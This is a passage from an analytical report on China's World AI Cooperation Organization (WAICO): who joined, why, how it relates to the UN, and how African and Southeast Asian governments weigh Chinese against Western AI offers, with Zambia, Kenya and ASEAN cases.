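| African states, of 54 | 39 | 13 |
| BRICS members, of 11 | 10 | 7 |
| ASEAN members, of 11 | 10 | 7 |
| G7 members, of 7 | 7 | 0 |

The G7's absence is unsurprising. The loss of African support is more awkward for China, which has made Africa central to its AI diplomacy. That support fell by two thirds between the resolution and the organization, compared with less than a third in BRICS and in ASEAN. Ghana, Rwanda, Uganda and Angola, which had sponsored China's resolution but not the American one, did not sign in Shanghai. Nigeria and Egypt did not sign either. Zambia is the only member among the four states that helped to table both resolutions.

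Some of this drop has little to do with China, because joining an organization usually involves several ministries, legal advice and perhaps a vote in parliament. More African states may sign once their governments complete these steps, but the slow growth in membership since July doesn't suggest that many are waiting to join.

Southeast Asia is WAICO's strongest region. Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Vietnam signed, while the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Timor-Leste did not. Every Central Asian state except Turkmenistan has joined. Pakistan is the only member in South Asia, and Oman and Iran are the only members in the Gulf. No Pacific island state has joined. In Latin America, Brazil joined, but Mexico, Argentina, Chile and Colombia did not.

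The 37 members have roughly 3.3 billion people, about two fifths of the world's population, and China alone accounts for more than 1.4 billion of them. A Chinese science exchange centre cited by SESEC estimates that the members have nearly half of the world's territory and population, which is somewhat high for population.

Many of WAICO's members trade and cooperate extensively with Western countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Serbia and Vietnam. Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba and Nicaragua, which oppose the United States, are also members, but such governments do not make up most of the membership. These five have an obvious interest in technology that the United States cannot withhold.

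### Why governments joined or stayed out

Kazakhstan has given the clearest reasons for joining. Tokayev told the conference in Shanghai that "no country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence", according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, a US-led group concerned with the supply chains behind AI. According to RUSI, it joined both because it needs technology from the US and China and wants a say in the rules.

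Казахстанская правда's *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026) reports that Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's minister responsible for AI, signed the AI Opportunity Partnership in Washington in June 2026. About three weeks later he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. The second signature is good evidence that Kazakhstan wants Chinese cooperation, but no evidence that it prefers China to the United States.

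Indonesia sent Airlangga Hartarto to sign. He is its coordinating minister for economic affairs and led its tariff talks with Washington in 2025. Judging from his post, the government was probably more interested in investment and industry than in China's principles. Indonesia had also been among the first 28 sponsors of China's UN resolution, so signing continued an existing policy.

Brazil is the more surprising member because it had just led the drafting of the Rio statement. It may have joined to influence the organization from within, or because it saw WAICO as a way to get technology without having to change its own laws. Both motives would fit Brazil's long-standing interest in digital sovereignty, but the Brazilian government has not given either as a reason.

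India is again the most important absentee. Its ties with the United States, including its place in Pax Silica, are often cited by commentators but are not enough to explain its absence, because Kazakhstan also belongs to Pax Silica and still joined. A general aversion to institutions based in China doesn't explain it either, because India is the second-largest shareholder in the Beijing-based Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank.

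The comparison with the bank is still useful, because India has a large, defined share of the votes there and borrows heavily for its own projects, while WAICO offers it much less. India already trains many AI engineers, runs its own AI diplomacy and hosted its own summit five months before the signing, so joining would mainly strengthen a rival's project. Its border dispute with China makes that harder to defend at home. These reasons seem more persuasive than Pax Silica, but they are also inferences.

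The usual explanation for why Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates stayed out is that they want to protect their access to American chips. Both are building very large data centres that need chips exported under US licences, so they have good reason to avoid antagonizing the US over an organization that offers them little yet. Oman, whose AI plans are much smaller, did sign. This explanation is plausible for Saudi Arabia and the UAE but rather weak for Egypt, which has no comparable chip deals to protect.

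### Does WAICO duplicate the UN?

The main objection to WAICO is that it conflicts with what its own members have said. In Rio, the BRICS leaders warned against fragmented and duplicate governance efforts. A year later, seven of the eleven BRICS governments had signed up to a separate organization whose stated aims include global governance. China also changed its approach. Its 2023 Initiative called for talks on a new institution within the UN, where every member state could have helped design it, but China then built WAICO outside the UN and asked others to join.

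Overlapping AI forums would hurt poor countries most. A large foreign ministry can send people to New York, Geneva and Shanghai, but a small one may have only two or three officials who understand AI, and every new council and working group takes up their time.

China and its supporters reply that WAICO will strengthen the UN. They can point to the agreement's third priority and to Guterres's presence at the signing. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in China's state-run Economic Daily (经济日报), adds that AI governance is already badly fragmented and that developing countries are seriously under-represented in it. The claim about under-representation is strong, since most states belong to none of the main initiatives outside the UN. But fragmentation is also an argument against China's position, because adding a new body does not reduce the number of existing ones.

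Guterres's attendance is weaker evidence of UN support than it looks, because he was also in Shanghai to promote the UN's own plans, and a Secretary-General cannot endorse an organization on behalf of the UN's members. His presence does show that he did not consider WAICO a threat worth boycotting. The promise to support the UN gives the General Assembly no say over WAICO's budget or programme, because WAICO is independent.

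A better defence is that rich countries set up an AI body outside the UN first. SESEC describes WAICO as a counterpart, oriented towards developing countries, to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which operates under the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies. That partnership is also outside the UN, and both Brazil and India belong to it. India can hardly object in principle to such bodies, so duplication is an unlikely reason for its absence from WAICO.

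How much WAICO conflicts with the UN's work on AI depends on what it does. It has no obvious equivalent of the UN's scientific panel, and without the United States, the European Union or India it cannot replace a dialogue among all governments. The two efforts overlap in capacity-building. China could contribute both to the global fund that Guterres wants and to WAICO, which is based in Shanghai. If it funds only WAICO, poor countries will still have another place to apply for support, but the UN will lose a potential donor.

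## African and Southeast Asian governments between Chinese and Western offers

Most African and Southeast Asian governments deal with both China and the West. Signing the WAICO agreement does not prevent a government from buying American software or taking European aid, and governments that stay out can still run Chinese AI models. So the purchases, loans and aid a government chooses are better evidence of its preferences than whether it signed.

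### China's offers

Xi announced China's main current offer at the World AI Conference in July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) lists three promises for the next five years: 5,000 places for developing countries in AI training and seminars, AI application centres with six regional groupings, including ASEAN and the African Union, and help for 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese AI weather-warning system.

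The training pledge comes to 1,000 places a year. If divided evenly, that would give seven or eight to each of the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. Those places could still help if they go to officials who write procurement rules or run a weather service, but they won't close any country's skills gap. By comparison, the Chinese company Huawei has promised to train 5,000 people in Zambia alone by 2028.

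MAZU may be more useful to a poor country than the training, because it is a finished system and people can benefit from its flood warnings without knowing anything about AI. The application centres are harder to judge because the ministry's account includes no budget, location or opening date. China had already launched an "AI+" International Cooperation Initiative in September 2025, which the World Internet Conference (2026), a China-based body, describes as covering welfare, science, industry, culture and talent. The initiative is too broad to count as a separate offer.

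China's most valuable contribution is probably its open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *UN Group of Friends reiterates AI commitment* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Pakistan's ambassador praised the Chinese model family DeepSeek at a Group of Friends event in 2025 as an opportunity for cooperation among developing countries. *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (Yan, 2026), a commentary on a Chinese state website, argues that such models have greatly lowered the cost of using AI. The models themselves do cost less, and a ministry can keep any it has downloaded even if China restricts later ones, but it still has to pay for chips, electricity and engineers.

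### American, European and British offers

American policy has moved from aid towards exports. In September 2024 the Biden administration and eight technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. They committed more than $100 million to widen access to models and computing power, train people and support local data sets in developing countries. The Trump administration closed USAID, the main US aid agency, in 2025 and gave the partnership no visible role in its AI diplomacy. It is unclear how much of the money the companies delivered.

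Trump's replacement policy is the American AI Exports Program, which he ordered in July 2025. Groups of companies assemble "full-stack" packages of hardware, data tools, models, security and applications, which American diplomats offer to foreign buyers. The packages exclude Chinese companies and technologies, according to a memo by the law firm Simpson Thacher (2026, *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program*). The International Trade Administration counted 78 applications (2026, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*). The Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups in November 2026, by which time it was calling the scheme the American SI Exports Program, short for "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*).

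The chosen groups get faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal finance. They do not get a contract, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026), so a foreign government still has to want the package and find the money. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the scheme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If so, it will mainly benefit rich buyers. A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, looks more useful to poorer countries because companies can propose a single deal without supplying the full stack.

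Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains, is more selective. It began with seven countries in December 2025 and had 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), while 35 had signed a separate statement on access to AI. In June, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) named the European Union, India and the United Arab Emirates among the members, but no African state. This gap is strange for a group that wants secure mineral supplies, given Zambia's copper and the Democratic Republic of the Congo's cobalt.

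European and British programmes are closer to traditional aid. Britain, Canada, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million AI for Development programme in 2023, with £38 million from Britain. Italy runs an AI Hub for African companies and researchers as part of its Mattei Plan for Africa. Its university minister promised joint higher education and researcher exchanges at a forum in Nairobi in February 2026, according to the Italian Embassy in Nairobi's *Press Release Nairobi AI Forum 2026* (2026). The EU's Global Gateway programme aims to raise €150 billion for Africa by 2027, but only a small part of this concerns AI. The total covers everything from railways to vaccines and relies heavily on loans and private investment.

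### What African governments have asked for

The African Union endorsed its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe its five aims: wider benefits from AI, stronger skills and infrastructure, lower risks, cooperation with industry, and regional and international partnerships. African governments also sorted the risks of AI into four categories. Environmental risks include electronic waste and the water that data centres use. System-level risks cover bias and data protection, and structural risks cover unemployment and unequal access. Risks to African values include misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge.

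The strategy is non-binding. It shares some wording with the EU's AI Act, but Okolo and Raji stress that its risk categories differ. They also list 13 African countries, including Zambia and Kenya, that had national AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025. Nigeria and Kenya had AI bills before parliament.

African leaders adopted the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in Kigali, Rwanda, in April 2025. In it, they called for a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, a continental AI council, affordable computing infrastructure and data sets under African control. The fund is supposed to combine public, private and philanthropic money. No outside power has offered close to that much for AI.

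China made its broadest promises to Africa at the 2024 summit of the Forum on China-Africa Cooperation. Xi offered 360 billion yuan (about $50 billion) in credit, aid and investment across all sectors over three years. The package included a digital technology cooperation centre, 20 digital demonstration projects and 60,000 training places in all subjects, but no separate sum for AI. Xi later pledged a twelfth as many AI training places to the whole developing world, which looks like a modest extension of the existing programme.

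African demand has shifted towards data centres and computing power, and training places do little to meet that demand. *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (Ndege, 2026) reports that AI was prominent at the Africa Forward Summit in Nairobi in May 2026.

### Zambia

Zambia, China's co-chair in the Group of Friends and a member of WAICO, has relied on Chinese suppliers for years. Huawei opened an office there in 2004. In 2013 Zambia hired another Chinese company, ZTE, to build a "Safe City" surveillance and police communications system. The system cost about $250 million, much of it borrowed from Chinese banks, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI use in Zambia's criminal justice system*.

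Li (2026), in *Zambian Bureaucratic Practices in Chinese-Financed Digital Projects*, studied how Zambian officials managed these projects under President Edgar Lungu and his successor, Hakainde Hichilema. Chinese lenders committed about $961.9 million to information and communication projects in Zambia, 77 per cent of it under Lungu. Infrastructure borrowing later contributed to the country's debt distress. Li found that officials had more freedom in managing the projects after Hichilema took office in 2021, but that their gains were limited.

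Hichilema's government has since deepened the relationship. In May 2026 its e-government agency signed a memorandum with Huawei to bring AI services to all 25 ministries. The memorandum provides for 5,000 training places from Huawei and a joint feasibility study for a national AI data centre, according to ITWeb Africa's *Zambia signs pact with Huawei to drive AI-powered e-gov't* (2026). The Lusaka Times (2026) describes the data centre plan as "co-investment", but a feasibility study is cheap and may not lead to a data centre.

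Biometric Update's *Zambia deepens digital sovereignty push with Huawei AI partnership* links the Huawei partnership to Zambia's wish for digital sovereignty. A data centre in Lusaka would benefit Zambia by bringing more government data under its control. But if Huawei supplies the equipment, Zambia will probably need Huawei to maintain and upgrade it.

Western partners have had more influence on Zambia's policy. Finland gave technical support and guidance for Zambia's national AI strategy and is working with the country on an AI pilot in 20 health facilities (ITWeb Africa, *Zambia strengthens Finland innovation ties*). Google plans an AI centre at the University of Zambia (ITWeb Africa, *Google to open AI centre of excellence in Zambia*). The United States offered a $120 million grant for digital transformation (ITWeb Africa, *Zambia secures $120m DX grant*), though Zambia probably did not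 receive all of it because of the American aid cuts of 2025.

Zambia has a Finnish-backed AI strategy and mostly Chinese infrastructure. This mix fits its ambassador's insistence at the UN that AI should serve development priorities.

### Kenya

Kenya also belongs to WAICO, but American companies matter more there. Its largest American project shows how uncertain such offers can be. In May 2024, during a state visit to Washington, President William Ruto announced a $1 billion data centre that Microsoft and G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, would build to run on geothermal power. Two years later, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026), the project was unlikely to go ahead, and Ruto blamed a shortage of electricity. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) gives a second reason,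 and both may well be true: the companies wanted Kenya to pay for a guaranteed amount of capacity every year, and it could not promise as much as Microsoft asked.

Chinese projects in Kenya have been smaller but easier to start. In 2019 Kenya agreed to about $170 million of Chinese concessional finance for Huawei to build a data centre and other systems at Konza, a planned technology city near Nairobi. Konza's managers have also signed a framework deal with another Chinese company, Guodong Network, which Business Today's *Konza Seeks Chinese Assistance in Setting Up its Digital Backbone* says covers cloud computing and AI. Kenya has to repay the Chinese loan whether or not anyone uses the data centre, so it still carries the risk that Microsoft wanted it to take on.

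Huawei trains Kenyans on a larger scale than Xi's pledge would. China Daily's *Huawei inks deal with Kenya to upgrade digital skills of local workforce* reports plans for 150 academies in technical colleges, where 1,000 students a year would earn Huawei certificates. In May 2026 the company signed an agreement with the Kenya School of Government, which trains civil servants (Kipkemoi, 2026, *KSG, Huawei seal deal to train public servants in AI, cybersecurity*). Huawei will train and certify 2,000 officials and 50 of the school's staff by 2029, according to a report that the Telecoms Chamber republished. The courses teach useful skills and also make Huawei products familiar to the people who will later choose equipment.

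Four months after that agreement, Kenya signed a declaration on responsible AI and research with the American developer Anthropic. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*, notes that Kenya signed only days after Anthropic named it in a report on threats. Kenya evidently sees no conflict between a Chinese company training its officials and an American one advising on responsible use.

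### Southeast Asia's split

ASEAN adopted its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. It is voluntary and written mainly for organizations that develop or use AI. It recommends that they follow seven principles, including transparency, fairness, security and accountability, and decide how closely people should supervise a system based on how likely and serious its errors are. Singapore led the work, and the guide closely resembles Singapore's earlier framework. ASEAN added advice on generative AI in 2025.

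In October 2024, ASEAN and China issued a joint statement on a sustainable and inclusive digital ecosystem, promising to cooperate on digital infrastructure and new technologies, including AI. A year later they signed an upgrade to their free trade agreement with a chapter on the digital economy. The upgrade is a treaty, so it carries more weight than the statement, but it deals with trade and doesn't replace ASEAN's AI guide with Chinese rules.

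When the two powers asked for signatures, the region divided. The table shows where five ASEAN members stood in July 2026.

| Country | Sponsored China's UN resolution | Signed WAICO agreement | Signed Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thailand | Yes | No | No |
| Singapore | Yes | No | Yes |
| Philippines | No | No | Yes |

No ASEAN member had joined both groups, as Kazakhstan had. Thailand joined neither, although its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference. According to the Chinese ministry, he and the other guests praised WAICO there.

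Malaysia joined WAICO, but its other choices have not consistently favoured China. It signed a trade agreement with the United States in October 2025, and its state of Johor hosts data centres for American and Chinese companies. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that Malaysia would deploy Huawei's AI chips on a national scale, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for exports of American AI chips, after American officials raised concerns that the chips were reaching China through Malaysia. Joining WAICO was much less likely to endanger Malaysia's access to American chips than publicly embracing Huawei's chips.

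The Philippines has a clearer preference for Washington. It joined Pax Silica in April 2026, and the two governments plan a 4,000-acre industrial zone on Luzon, according to Bernama's *Philippines Joins US-Led Pax Silica* (2026). The Philippines also has a bitter dispute with China in the South China Sea. *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* (Simanjuntak, 2026) reports that 76.8 per cent of Filipino respondents to the 2026 survey by Singapore's ISEAS institute would choose the United States over China if they had to. The zone also has opponents at home, and protesters in Manila objected in June to foreign companies' control of Philippine minerals.

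Singapore is more puzzling because it was a founding member of Pax Silica even though 66.3 per cent of its respondents in the same survey chose China, up from 47.1 per cent a year earlier. The survey can't settle the matter, because it polls officials, academics, business people and other professionals rather than the general public, and doesn't ask specifically about AI policy. Simanjuntak explains the signature as a way for Singapore to balance, with little sacrifice, its trade with China against its military ties with the United States. Singapore has also used Chinese technology where it suits. In 2025 its national AI programme chose a model from the Chinese company Alibaba as a base for Sea-Lion, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, which had previously used American models.

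### Dependence and hedging

The worry that WAICO members will end up with Chinese standards is part of a wider fear of dependence on China. Other observers see governments hedging, which means keeping good relations with rival powers and taking what is useful from each. The two readings mostly describe different stages of the same process, though they are often treated as opposed. A government hedges when it chooses partners and becomes dependent later, once changing suppliers costs too much.

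Evidence from Zambia supports both readings. The country has Finnish, American and Chinese partners, but a field researcher writing for the Georgetown Africa-China Initiative finds that its digital and telecommunications sector obviously depends on Chinese technology, experts, firms and standards. The researcher also warns against treating China as a single actor, because Huawei, ZTE and the broadcaster StarTimes compete fiercely and have lobbied Zambian ministries to reopen one another's contracts. That competition gives Zambia some bargaining power, though all three companies are Chinese. Li found that a change of government brought only limited gains, which suggests that freedom is hard to recover once the equipment is in place.

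The evidence that these governments also adopt Chinese rules is much weaker. Finland helped with Zambia's AI strategy, the African Union's strategy shares language with the EU's AI Act, and Singapore shaped ASEAN's AI guide. Surveillance is the main exception. The Oxford institute counts Zambia among 11 African countries that have adopted a Chinese-style Safe City model, which affects how police watch people regardless of the national AI strategy. But Zambia ordered its system a decade before Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative, so China's recent diplomacy can't explain that decision.

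Depending on the United States also carries risks. American officials want the world's AI infrastructure to rest on what the International Trade Administration calls "American technology, standards, and values". In June 2026 Washington abruptly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Although it later reversed the decision, India asked for assurances that access would not be restricted again. Simanjuntak also quotes Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, calling digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive", a position unlikely to appeal to the governments that recently asked for more of it in Kigali and Rio.

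Okolo and Raji, who both research African AI policy, see the problem as concentrated power in general. They list Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Baidu as companies that set standards for everyone else. In this view, a country that switches from Huawei to Microsoft gains little control.

Malaysia, Singapore and Kenya are better described as hedging than as dependent, because all three have working alternatives and use them. The description fits Zambia less well, because a government can play suppliers against each other only if more than one will build what it needs, which is often not the case in the poorest countries. Simanjuntak suggests that ASEAN members could bargain together for technology transfer and for advance notice before Washington cuts off access to a model, but doubts that they will, since the members with the most minerals have the best reason to make their own deals.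 African governments could make similar demands of China through the African Union, starting with the budget and the choice of suppliers for the cooperation centre that Xi has promised them.
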